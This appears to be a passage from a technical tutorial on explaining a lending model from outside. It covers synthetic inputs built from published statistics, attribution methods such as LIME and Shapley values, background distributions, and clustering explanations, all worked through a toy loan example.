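2. Keep the first as *g*₁ = 1.0 and mix the two to get *g*₂ = 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.2. The weight 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²), which keeps the spread of *g*₂ at 1. Over many draws, *g*₁ and *g*₂ have a correlation of 0.6.
3. Find the share of the bell curve below each number. It is 0.84 for 1.0 and 0.58 for 0.2.
4. Look up those quantiles in the bank's statistics. This applicant has an income at the 84th percentile and a debt at the 58th.

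With more features, step 2 uses the whole correlation matrix, which lists the correlation between every pair of features. Each feature keeps its own marginal distribution because step 4 reads values from the bank's figures for that feature.

A yes/no flag that is on in 5% of records comes on when its number from step 3 is above 0.95. In the loan model, the bank reports a correlation of 1 between the two flags, so both get the same number and always come on together, in 5% of inputs. Adding this one figure corrects the whole summary, and the shares for debt and income return to 38% and 57%.

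If the flags had a weaker correlation of 0.5, both would be on in 0.25% + 0.5 × 4.75% = 2.6% of real records. But putting 0.5 straight into step 2 turns both on in only 1.2% of inputs, because cutting a bell curve into on and off discards much of the correlation. The outsider would have to use about 0.82 to get the right share, so the bank should say which kind of correlation it is reporting.

The number of pairs also grows quickly. With *d* features there are *d*(*d* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for the loan model and 253 for the 23 features of the Taiwanese credit-card data. DARWIN, a medical dataset with 450 features and only 174 people, has 101,025 pairs, so the complete correlation matrix would contain more numbers than the records. Under differential privacy, each correlation would also need its own share of ε.

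A bank could release only the strongest correlations, but the outsider can't simply fill the gaps with zeros. If income and loan size have a correlation of 0.9, and so do loan size and debt, then income and debt must have a correlation of at least 0.62. No set of applicants could produce a matrix with a zero there.

Even a complete matrix misses patterns that involve three or more features at once. For example, three on/off features might each be on half the time, with the third on exactly when the first two differ. Every pair would have zero correlation, so a Gaussian copula would produce all eight combinations equally often, although only four can occur.

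### Using known constraints

Sometimes the outsider knows facts about the features beyond the statistics. For example, they might learn from the bank's documentation that the two flags always occur together. The simplest way to use this is to draw each feature independently and discard every input that breaks the rule.

Filtering out the impossible inputs still leaves the distortion. Of the independent draws, 90.25% have no flags on and 0.25% have both, so the filter keeps 90.5% of them. Both flags are on in 0.25/90.5 = 0.28% of the remaining inputs, up from 0.25%. Each flag is therefore on in only 0.28% of inputs, instead of the 5% given on the bank's page. An outsider should instead draw one flag at its real frequency and copy its value to the other. Maximum entropy gives the same answer, since *q* = 0.05 is the only value that fits both the frequencies and the constraint.

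| How the outsider draws inputs | Flag rule | Debt | Income | Exactly one flag on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| Independently, with real frequencies | 0.25% | 39.9% | 59.85% | 9.5% |
| Independently, then filtered | 0.28% | 39.9% | 59.8% | 0% |
| With the flags' correlation, or by copying one flag | 5% | 38% | 57% | 0% |
| Real applicants | 5% | 38% | 57% | 0% |

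Filtering independent draws doesn't work when one feature is calculated from others, because almost none of the draws would be consistent. A small credit dataset that Visani uses as an illustration lists each applicant's income, loan amount and ratio of loan to income. One applicant has an income of 59,000 and a loan of 35,000, so the ratio is 0.59. Independent draws could pair the same income and loan with a ratio of 0.10. The outsider should draw the income and the loan, then calculate the ratio.

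Existing tools offer limited help with this. DiCE lets users narrow a feature's range or hold its value fixed, but each setting applies to a single feature, so users cannot express a rule about two features together.

### Asking a language model to design the sampler

Recent work has tried giving a language model a summary of the data and having it write the sampling program. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, call their system TabSSD. It first trains a small decision tree for each feature, which tries to predict that feature from all the others. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiments, then receives

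- the type and range of each feature;
- the features that each tree uses for its splits, in order of importance;
- a score for how well each tree predicts;
- the complete rules of one further tree, which predicts the label (the outcome that the dataset records, such as whether a client defaulted), with the distribution of labels at the end of each branch.

It receives neither the records nor the real feature names. From this summary it writes a Python program that specifies the order in which to generate the features and how each should depend on the others.

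The programs vary widely between datasets. For Adult, the program first generates age, relationship and years of education, then derives the named level of education from the years. For Blood, a dataset of 748 blood donors whose four features are almost functions of one another, the program fits a separate Gaussian copula within each branch of the label tree and keeps the results inside the known ranges. Because the program is ordinary code, an expert can add constraints, such as a rule that two diagnoses can't occur together.

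TabSSD does not solve the outsider's problem. Its language model works from limited information, but the program that generates the synthetic records needs the real records when it runs. The data owner runs ten candidate programs on its own computers, rejects those that are too slow or score badly on a test of privacy risk, and keeps the one whose output is closest to the real data.

The summary could still be worth sharing with an outsider. In the loan data, a tree that predicts "paper application" would split on "address not verified" and be right every time. That split and the two 5% frequencies are enough to show that the flags coincide. The summary also needs only one tree per feature, so it grows much more slowly than a correlation matrix. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that the trees may miss weak connections or ones that involve several features. In the example where the third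 flag depends on whether the other two differ, no single split improves the prediction, so a tree may never find the pattern.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 12 datasets against nine other generators that all had access to the training records. Their marginal error measures how far each feature's distribution is from the real one, averaged over features. Their pairwise error does the same for relationships between features, averaged over all pairs. The table compares TabSSD with TabDiff, a neural-network generator that learns to turn random noise into records. "Default" in the table is the Taiwanese credit-card data.

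| Dataset | TabSSD, marginal | TabSSD, pairwise | TabDiff, marginal | TabDiff, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5.44% | 3.53% | 0.64% | 1.47% |
| Blood | 3.32% | 2.68% | 5.83% | 40.86% |
| Default | 1.00% | 5.09% | 1.23% | 1.38% |
| Average of all 12 | 3.80% | 3.89% | 3.74% | 6.94% |

TabSSD had the lowest average pairwise error of any method except SMOTE, which interpolates between real records and so stays very close to them. But TabSSD's lead over TabDiff comes entirely from the Blood dataset. Without it, TabSSD averages 4.00% and TabDiff 3.85%. That is still a good result for a language model that was given no records.

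The Blood result also shows that a generator with access to every training record can reproduce each feature fairly well and still get the relationships between features badly wrong. On Default, TabSSD had the lowest marginal error of the ten methods, but its pairwise error was more than four times that of the best method.

A method can have low average errors on both measures and still badly understate a rare rule. Suppose the two flags are the only related features in the loan data. Independent draws would then have a marginal error of zero. The pairwise error would be 9.5% for the two flags and zero for the other nine pairs, an average of 0.95%. That is about a quarter of TabSSD's average, even though independent draws shrink the flag rule to a twentieth of its real size.

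## Explaining single decisions without real background data

Once an outsider has a few thousand synthetic applicants and their scores, the next step is to find out why the model gave each score. Attribution methods explain a score by comparing the applicant with another, such as a slightly different applicant or the average one. The choice of comparison determines which statistics the outsider needs.

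### Gradients

A gradient compares an applicant with an almost identical one. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. This requires no statistics. Someone with a neural network's weights can calculate the gradient exactly, and someone with query access can estimate each rate by submitting the applicant twice with slightly different values for that feature.

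For a renter with z1 = 1, z2 = 0.5 and both flags off, raising income from 1 to 1.01 raises the score from 1 to 1.01, so the gradient for income is 1. The gradient for debt is 0. For an owner with the same finances, the gradient is 0 for income and −1 for debt. If both flags are on, both gradients are 0 because the score stays at −3.

The three strategies therefore have three different pairs of gradients, but the loan model suits this method unusually well. A yes/no feature can't change by a small amount, so it has no gradient. Scores from models built from decision trees move in jumps, so their gradients are zero almost everywhere. The same is true for an outsider who sees only approvals and refusals. Comparing gradients for features in different units, such as euros and years, also requires at least the features' standard deviations.

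Integrated Gradients, a variant for models with smooth scores, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a chosen baseline input *x′* to the applicant *x*. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give the attribution to feature *i* as

(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where *f* is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. The attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. If the baseline is a renter with average income and debt, the renter above scores 1 point more, and income gets the whole point. The outsider needed only two averages for this.

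### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the linear formula that LIME fits to its invented inputs as the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + Ω(*g*),

summed over the invented inputs *z*. The term Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice means a limit on the number of features in the formula. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance from *z* to the case and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. An input at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has a weight of only 0.02.

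The neighbourhood's width can change the explanation completely. Suppose the flags stay off and LIME fits its formula to the raw values of the other three features. If the neighbourhood is so narrow that it contains only renters, the formula for our renter is z1, which is correct. If it is so wide that all inputs count about equally, four in ten of them are owners, and the best linear formula is 0.6 × z1 − 0.4 × z2. LIME would then give every applicant this formula, which the model doesn't use for any of them.

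LIME uses feature statistics to generate the invented inputs, and it uses the standard deviations among those statistics to put the distances on a common scale. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear formula may fit badly if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, but an outsider can check this by measuring how well the formula matches the model's scores on the invented inputs.

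LIME can reveal problems that accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The explanation for one post showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism".

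### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the earnings rise when they join. That amount depends on who has already joined, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. To explain a model, researchers treat the features as the members and the model's score as the earnings.

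Let *v*(*S*) be the average score when the explainer knows only the applicant's values for the features in a set *S*. With *d* features in total, the attribution to feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over every set *S* that does not contain *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in *S*, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. With three features, it is 1/3 when *i* comes first or last and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second.

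The attributions add up to the applicant's score minus the average score. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that meet three conditions: they account for the whole score, they give nothing to absent features, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.

LIME and Shapley values also answer different questions. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) illustrates this with a model that predicts car crashes. Shapley values explain why a driver's predicted risk differs from the average over all drivers, while LIME compares the driver with similar drivers.

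The calculation needs *v* for every set of features, or 32 sets for the five features of the loan model and 8.4 million for the 23 features of the Taiwanese credit-card data. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit at about ten features. Kernel SHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, avoids computing *v* for most sets by sampling them and fitting a weighted regression to the results. Even for the loan model, averaging over 1,000 background inputs takes about 30,000 queries per applicant, and a bank may not allow that many.

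### When averages are enough

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds the results to a constant. Before feature *i* is known, it contributes *w*ᵢ times its mean, written E[*x*ᵢ]. Afterwards, it contributes *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. The difference is the same whichever features came before, so every order gives the same credit and

φᵢ = *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ]).

Suppose income is measured in thousands and has a weight of 0.02, the average income is 40,000 and an applicant earns 60,000. The attribution to income is then 0.02 × (60 − 40) = 0.4. The outsider can find the weight with two queries and needs only the mean from the bank. The formula holds even if the features are correlated, as long as the explainer fills in missing features independently of the known ones.

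An additive model's score is the sum of one curve per feature, and explaining it requires slightly more information. A feature's attribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the curve's average height, so the outsider needs each feature's whole marginal distribution but still no correlations.

### Two loan applicants

The loan model is not additive, because ownership determines whether it uses income or debt. We compare the earlier renter, with z1 = 1 and z2 = 0.5, to an owner with the same finances. Both flags are off for each applicant, and we assume that income, debt and ownership are independent. Standardised income and debt each average zero, and 40% of applicants own their home.

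If the outsider knows only that income is 1, there is a 60% chance that the model uses income and a 40% chance that it uses debt, which averages zero, so the average score is 0.6. If the outsider knows only that debt is 0.5, the average score is 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2. The table lists all eight cases.

| Known features | Average score for the renter | Average score for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
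| Income | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Debt | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Ownership | 0 | 0 |
| Income and debt | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Income and ownership | 1 | 0 |
| Debt and ownership | 0 | −0.5 |
| All three | 1 | −0.5 |

Each attribution has four terms. In the first, the feature comes first. In the middle two, it follows one other feature, and in the last it follows both. For the renter, this gives

- income: 1/3 × (0.6 − 0) + 1/6 × (0.4 + 0.2) + 1/6 × (1 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 0) = 0.8;
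- debt: 1/3 × (−0.2 − 0) + 1/6 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/3 × (1 − 1) = −0.1;
- ownership: 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (1 − 0.6) + 1/6 × (0 + 0.2) + 1/3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3.

They add up to the score of 1. For the owner, the same steps give

- income: 1/3 × (0.6 − 0) + 1/6 × (0.4 + 0.2) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/3 × (−0.5 + 0.5) = 0.3;
- debt: 1/3 × (−0.2 − 0) + 1/6 × (0.4 − 0.6) + 1/6 × (−0.5 − 0) + 1/3 × (−0.5 − 0) = −0.35;
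- ownership: 1/3 × (0 − 0) + 1/6 × (0 − 0.6) + 1/6 × (−0.5 + 0.2) + 1/3 × (−0.5 − 0.4) = −0.45.

The attributions add up to −0.5. The model never uses a renter's debt, yet the renter's debt has an attribution of −0.1. This is because debt comes before ownership in some orders, when there is still a 40% chance that the applicant is an owner and the debt counts. Attributions are thus a poor guide to which features the model used for this person. They describe how each feature moved the score away from the average.

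For this renter, the gradients are 1 for income and 0 for debt, a wide LIME neighbourhood gives slopes of 0.6 and −0.4, and the Shapley values are 0.8 and −0.1. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that attribution methods differ too much to all formalise the same idea of an important feature. An outsider should therefore use one method throughout and state what it compares.

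### Filling in the missing features

The worked example assumed that ownership, income and debt are unrelated. In general, someone has to choose the values that replace the missing ones. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) note in *Beyond Attribution* that LIME and Kernel SHAP both keep some of the applicant's values and replace the rest with a fixed value or with draws from a distribution that the user chooses.

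A fixed baseline value is simple but can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model with height, weight and gender as features. With a baseline of zero, a man's gender has an attribution of 0 in a model that codes men as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model that codes them as 1. Using the average as the baseline avoids this, but the average gender is half male and half female, which matches no real person.

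Drawing from a distribution, called the background, avoids relying on one arbitrary person, but the choice of distribution still affects the explanation. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) explains a model that adds up its features. With a background of zeros, each attribution equals the feature's own value. With a background spread evenly between 0 and 10, each is about 5 lower. Both results are correct because, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, a different background defines a different quantity to estimate.

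There are three main ways to draw the missing values:

- The **product of marginals** draws each missing feature separately, ignoring all the others.
- The **joint distribution of the missing features** preserves the relationships among them but ignores the applicant's known values. In practice, the explainer copies all the missing values from one real record. Papers usually call the results "marginal" or "interventional" Shapley values, although they need more than the marginal distributions.
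- The **conditional distribution** also takes account of the known values, as if copying from a real person who matches the applicant on them. Papers call the results "conditional" or "observational" Shapley values.

The loan flags show how these differ. Suppose we explain only the effect of the flags for a renter with z1 = 1 and both flags on, keeping income, debt and ownership fixed. The score is −3 with both flags on and 1 otherwise. If the bank simplifies its program so that "paper application" alone triggers the −3, every real applicant gets the same score as before, because the flags always coincide in the bank's data.

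| How the explainer fills in the flags | Original rule: paper, address | Paper-only rule: paper, address |
|---|---|---|
| Product of marginals | −1.995, −1.995 | −3.8, 0 |
| Joint distribution of the missing flags | −1.9, −1.9 | −3.8, 0 |
| Conditional distribution | −1.9, −1.9 | −1.9, −1.9 |

When neither flag is known, the average score is 0.99 under the product of marginals, which turns both flags on in only 0.25% of draws, and 0.8 under the other two. This difference has little effect on the attributions. For rare flags, drawing them independently distorts the estimate of how often a rule applies much more than it distorts the explanation of a case where the rule applies.

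The error can be larger for ordinary features. Suppose owners earn more than renters, with an average z1 of 0.6 for owners and −0.4 for renters. Suppose also that debt is unrelated to income and ownership. For the first renter, the joint distribution gives attributions of 0.92 to income and 0.42 to ownership, instead of 0.8 and 0.3. The attribution to debt stays at −0.1.

### What the outsider can compute

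Feature statistics are enough only for the product of marginals, except in special cases such as the linear model. Sampling from the joint distribution requires real records, or synthetic inputs built from correlations as well as feature statistics. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the Shapley values for a background are the average of the values for each background input on its own. An outsider can therefore save the values for each input and reweight them if better information arrives later. For the flagged renter under the original rule, a background applicant with no flags gives −2 for each flag, and one with both gives 0. If the bank reveals that both flags are on for 5% of applicants and the rest have none, each flag's value is 0.95 × (−2) = −1.9, with no new queries.

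The conditional distribution is hard to estimate, even for the bank. Chen and colleagues give the example of finding the average score of people who are 5.879 feet tall, when there may be hardly anyone of exactly that height. Each additional known feature makes the problem worse.

If all features follow a joint normal distribution, also called Gaussian, their means and covariance matrix are enough. The covariance matrix lists each feature's variance and the covariance of each pair, which is their correlation times both standard deviations. Write *K* for the known features and *M* for the missing ones. The expected values of the missing features are

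μ_M + Σ_MK Σ_KK⁻¹ (*x*_K − μ_K),

where μ stands for the means, Σ_KK is the part of the matrix for the known features, and Σ_MK is the part that connects missing and known features. If income and debt have a correlation of 0.6 and we know that z1 = 1, the expected z2 is 0.6. The matrix also gives the remaining variance, here 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the outsider can draw realistic values around that mean.

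For a linear model, the conditional means are enough. Suppose the score is z1 − z2, where z1 = 1 is income and z2 = 0.5 is debt. The average score is 0 when neither feature is known, 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 when only income is known, 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 when only debt is known, and 0.5 when both are known. Averaging each feature's effect over the two orders in which they can be revealed gives 0.55 for income and −0.05 for debt. Filling in the missing feature without using the known one gives 1 and −0.5. Much of the difference arises because people with high incomes tend to have high debt, which partly cancels the benefit of high income.

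If the features are not normally distributed, the outsider can apply the same formula within a Gaussian copula. However, *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) calls this copula quite restrictive in the kinds of dependence it can represent.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers disagree about which background is right even when they have all the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional distribution, but assumed independence in their calculations because that distribution was too hard to obtain. Aas and colleagues tried to improve this approximation. Janzing and colleagues replied that SHAP should have been defined the way Lundberg and Lee calculated it.

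Their argument is about cause and effect inside the program. Setting an input to a value does not change the other inputs, even if the features they represent are correlated in the outside world, so the explainer should not change them either. They give the example of a model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ whose two yes/no features are always equal in the data. When both features are 1, the unused *x*₂ gets an attribution of 0.25 under the conditional distribution, but 0 with unconditional draws.

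Others say that unconditional draws test the model on impossible people. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that a model's behaviour on such inputs is uncontrolled, because training never covered them. They also object to explaining two models differently when both behave identically on all real data, as happens with the two versions of the flag rule in the table. A model's owner can also make explainers that rely on implausible inputs misleading, by designing the model's behaviour on those inputs to hide how it treats real cases.

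The experiments on both sides are less decisive than they look, because each measured error in a way that made a result favouring the other side unlikely. Aas and colleagues tested a linear model with three normally distributed features and found that every alternative beat the original Kernel SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05, but they counted the conditional Shapley values as the truth. Janzing and colleagues found that unconditional draws did better on simulated data and on smartphone measurements of human activity, but they measured error against *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − E[*x*ᵢ]), which is exactly what unconditional draws produce for a linear model.

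Frye and colleagues tested explanations against a more independent answer. They generated 10,000 records with 20 features. In 99% of records, all the features were near 0 or all were near 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. A detector separated the two kinds perfectly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give its five largest attributions to those five features. Explanations using unconditional draws failed this test in a quarter of cases with the least noise and in two-thirds with the most, while those using the conditional distribution failed far less often. The unconditional draws mixed features from different records, which created new outliers during the calculation. An outsider with only feature statistics would presumably do at least as badly, because each feature on its own looks like a coin toss between 0 and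 1.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between conditional and unconditional attributions depends on the purpose. For a rejected borrower, they favour explanations that are "true to the model", which credit only features the model uses. They trained a linear model to predict default on LendingClub loans, then reset each applicant's features to their means, starting with those the explanation ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster with the unconditional ranking than with the conditional one. This is expected, because in a linear model a feature's unconditional attribution is exactly how much resetting that feature to its mean lowers the output.

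For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer explanations that are "true to the data". They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 because they also give credit to genes that the model did not use but that are correlated with those it did. In a linear model of mortality that excluded body mass index, conditional attributions still gave it credit through correlated features such as waist circumference. This property may help to detect discrimination, since a lending model that excludes a sensitive feature could still depend on it indirectly through correlated features.

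Some methods fall between conditional and unconditional attribution. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) criticises conditional attributions for depending too heavily on the data, and unconditional ones for depending on model behaviour that may never matter. Its method keeps the unconditional approach but restricts it to plausible inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses knowledge of which features influence which others in the real world. An outsider with only feature statistics cannot reliably recognise implausible combinations and would have to get causal knowledge elsewhere.

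Counterfactuals can also describe impossible people, even when they change the input only slightly. Sun, Aoki and Wilson (2025), in *No D_train*, describe a method that finds counterfactuals by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, without the training data. They report that it needed significantly fewer and smaller changes to the input than four other methods. Users can reduce the risk of impossible results by specifying causal constraints and features that must not change.

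Being true to the model is the better aim for an outsider describing a bank's model, and feature statistics only allow unconditional draws anyway. If the bank also shares correlations, approximate conditional attributions are worth calculating too. Under the paper-only rule, "address not verified" would get 0 with unconditional draws and −1.9 with conditional ones. The outsider would learn that the model ignores this feature, but that people whose address the bank could not verify still get the low score.

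## Clustering explanations into decision strategies

An outsider who has explained 10,000 synthetic loan applications has 50,000 attributions, too many to read. The quickest way to summarize them is to take one average per feature, but the averages can describe a way of deciding that the model never uses. Sorting the explanations into groups takes more work but can avoid this problem.

### What an average hides

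Suppose income and debt follow independent bell curves and have no connection with ownership. If we set the flags aside for now, the Shapley calculation from the previous section gives every applicant's attributions:

| | Income | Debt | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 0.8 × z1 | −0.2 × z2 | 0.2 × (z1 + z2) |
| Owners | 0.3 × z1 | −0.7 × z2 | −0.3 × (z1 + z2) |

These numbers average to zero if their signs are kept. Their absolute values, over inputs drawn independently from the feature statistics, average 0.48 for income, 0.32 for debt, 0.27 for ownership and less than 0.02 for each flag. Income matters four times as much as debt for a typical renter and less than half as much for a typical owner, but a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that it matters one and a half times as much.

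In an example from *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), a neural network may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow. A heat map colours each pixel by its attribution, and the average heat map for all the ship pictures highlights only the centre.

In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a small medical example in which a decision tree predicts a disease from a patient's age and the share of relatives who have it. They count a feature as important if a small change to it would flip the prediction. On average, age is more important than family history, but the averages hide differences between groups of patients. Both features matter for young patients with many affected relatives, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with few affected relatives, and neither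 matters for older patients.

### From attributions to clusters

Most methods for finding such groups follow the same steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every input.
2. Normalise the explanations, so that they differ only in ways the analyst cares about.
3. Choose a distance that measures how different two explanations are.
4. Run a clustering algorithm, such as k-means.
5. Describe each cluster by its typical explanation, the inputs in it and its share of all inputs.

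The second and third steps look like technicalities, but they largely determine the result. Take three applicants with both flags off:

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Ownership | Shares of the total, signs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renter, z1 = 1, z2 = 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 67%, 8%, 25% |
| Renter, z1 = −1, z2 = −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 67%, 8%, 25% |
| Owner, z1 = 1, z2 = 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.35 | −0.45 | 27%, 32%, 41% |

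The model uses the same rule for both renters, but the straight-line distance between their attributions is 1.72, while the first renter is only 0.94 from the owner. Clustering the raw attributions would therefore tend to separate good scores from bad ones, which the outsider could have done without any explanations. If the outsider drops the signs and divides each attribution by the applicant's total, the distance between the renters falls to 0 and their distance to the owner is 0.49. Approvals and refusals then share a cluster, so the analyst has to report them separately. The outsider could instead compare only the features' rankings, but then a feature that is barely ahead counts the same as one that is far ahead.

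To see what an analyst would read, we can replace the clustering algorithm with a simple rule that gives nearly the same groups and lets us calculate exactly. The rule sorts 10,000 independently drawn inputs into three groups, according to whether income, debt or the two flags together have the largest attribution.

| Largest attribution | Inputs | Share | Who is in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6,080 | 60.8% | 83% renters |
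| Debt | 3,895 | 39.0% | 76% owners |
| Flags | 25 | 0.25% | Everyone with both flags on |

The shares for income and debt are close to the 59.85% and 39.9% of these inputs that the model actually scores by each rule, but only because the errors in the two directions almost cancel. About a fifth of the inputs are in the wrong group. For example, a renter with z1 = 0.1 and z2 = 2 has an attribution of 0.08 for income and −0.4 for debt, so she falls in the debt group, although the model doesn't use her debt. The model scores all renters by income and all owners by debt, but an analyst using these groups might write "most" instead of "all".

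Gradients would avoid the problem here because each of the model's three rules has its own pair of gradients, so any clustering algorithm would find three groups without errors. Few real models can be separated this easily.

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the best-known method of this kind, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy. They developed it for image classifiers, where examining heat maps one at a time had become the bottleneck. The method works as follows:

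1. It computes a heat map for every picture of interest. The original version uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the pixels by working backwards through the network and so requires the weights.
2. It shrinks the heat maps to the same small size, which speeds up the analysis and makes it less sensitive to small shifts.
3. It applies spectral clustering, which groups items by the links between them.
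4. It looks for a jump in a list of numbers called eigenvalues, which indicates how many clusters there are.
5. Optionally, it draws the result with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a flat map.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out the mathematics of the third step. Each heat map *h* becomes a point in a network. The link between heat maps *i* and *j* has the strength

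*s*ᵢⱼ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

or zero if neither is among the other's nearest neighbours. Let *S* be the table of all these strengths and *D* the table with each point's total on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm computes *L* = *I* − *D*⁻¹*S*, where *I* is the identity matrix, and finds its eigenvalues and eigenvectors. Each eigenvalue near zero corresponds to a group with few links to the rest.

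Suppose two heat maps highlight a horse and two highlight a caption. The strength is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.33, 1.83 and 1.83, and the large jump after the second indicates two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.33 has one value for the two horse maps and the opposite value for the two caption maps, so a simple algorithm such as k-means can separate them.

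The horse and the caption come from the paper's main example, a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 pictures. The classifier used Fisher vectors, an older technique, but recognised horses about as well as a modern neural network. Its heat maps highlighted the lower left corner of many horse pictures, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed. When the researchers cut out the tag, the classifier became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

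Individual heat maps were enough to find the tag. SpRAy added an overview of all the horse pictures, with four clusters in which the classifier relied on

- a horse and its rider;
- a source tag in a portrait-format picture;
- hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding;
- a source tag in a landscape-format picture.

Two of these four clusters surely reflect the same strategy, so counting clusters would overstate the number of strategies by one. SpRAy compares heat maps position by position, and a tag presumably ends up in a different place when the method shrinks a tall picture and a wide one to the same shape.

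The other discovery made with SpRAy is better evidence that clustering is worth the effort. The neural network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had looked through heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this. Large gaps in the eigenvalues for the aeroplane class led them to the cluster. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

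The method groups explanations instead of the inputs themselves, and this choice affects the results. The preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes a test on recordings of a network playing the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball. Clustering the heat maps isolated important phases of play that were much less clear when the researchers clustered the raw frames.

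A person still has to interpret the result. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) notes that users of the original method read the cluster structure from the eigenvalues by hand. It extends the method by feeding the eigenvectors into t-SNE or UMAP, two similar mapping techniques, and people then inspect the output.

### One formula can look like two strategies

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2021) describes a more general form of SpRAy that suits an outsider. It explains each input by any method, normalises the explanations and clusters them. The paper applies it to a table of data about concrete, in which a neural network predicts a sample's strength from its age and ingredients. On a t-SNE map of the explanations, one region contains samples predicted to be strong because they have a lot of cement, and another contains samples predicted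 to be weak because the concrete is young.

The two regions are called typical decision strategies, but a model that only added up points for cement and points for age would produce them too. Such a model would use the same formula for every sample, yet a sample with an unusual amount of cement would get a large attribution for cement, and a very young one would get a large attribution for age. The map alone can't show whether the network does anything more complicated.

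In the loan example, suppose a rival bank scores every applicant by the same formula, z1 − z2. The attributions are z1 for income and −z2 for debt. Sorting applicants by the larger attribution puts half in an "income" group and half in a "debt" group, so the summary looks much like the one for the original bank, which actually uses two rules. Both summaries correctly describe which feature moved each score furthest from the average, but not whether the model would have ignored the other feature.

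An outsider with query access can tell the two models apart by changing the inputs, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the tag. For the rival bank, changing the debt of anyone in the income group changes their score. For the original bank, it changes the score for only 17% of that group. All of them own their home, so the test also leads the outsider to the missing condition, ownership.

Some methods build this kind of test into the explanation. Meng and colleagues describe VINE, which clusters curves instead of single numbers. Each curve shows how the model's output for one input changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. In the loan model, the income curve rises steadily for every renter without both flags and is flat for everyone else. For the rival bank, every applicant's income curve has the same slope, so the curves would form only one cluster. An outsider can draw the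 curves using only queries and the range of each feature, but 50 points on each curve for 10,000 inputs would take half a million queries per feature.

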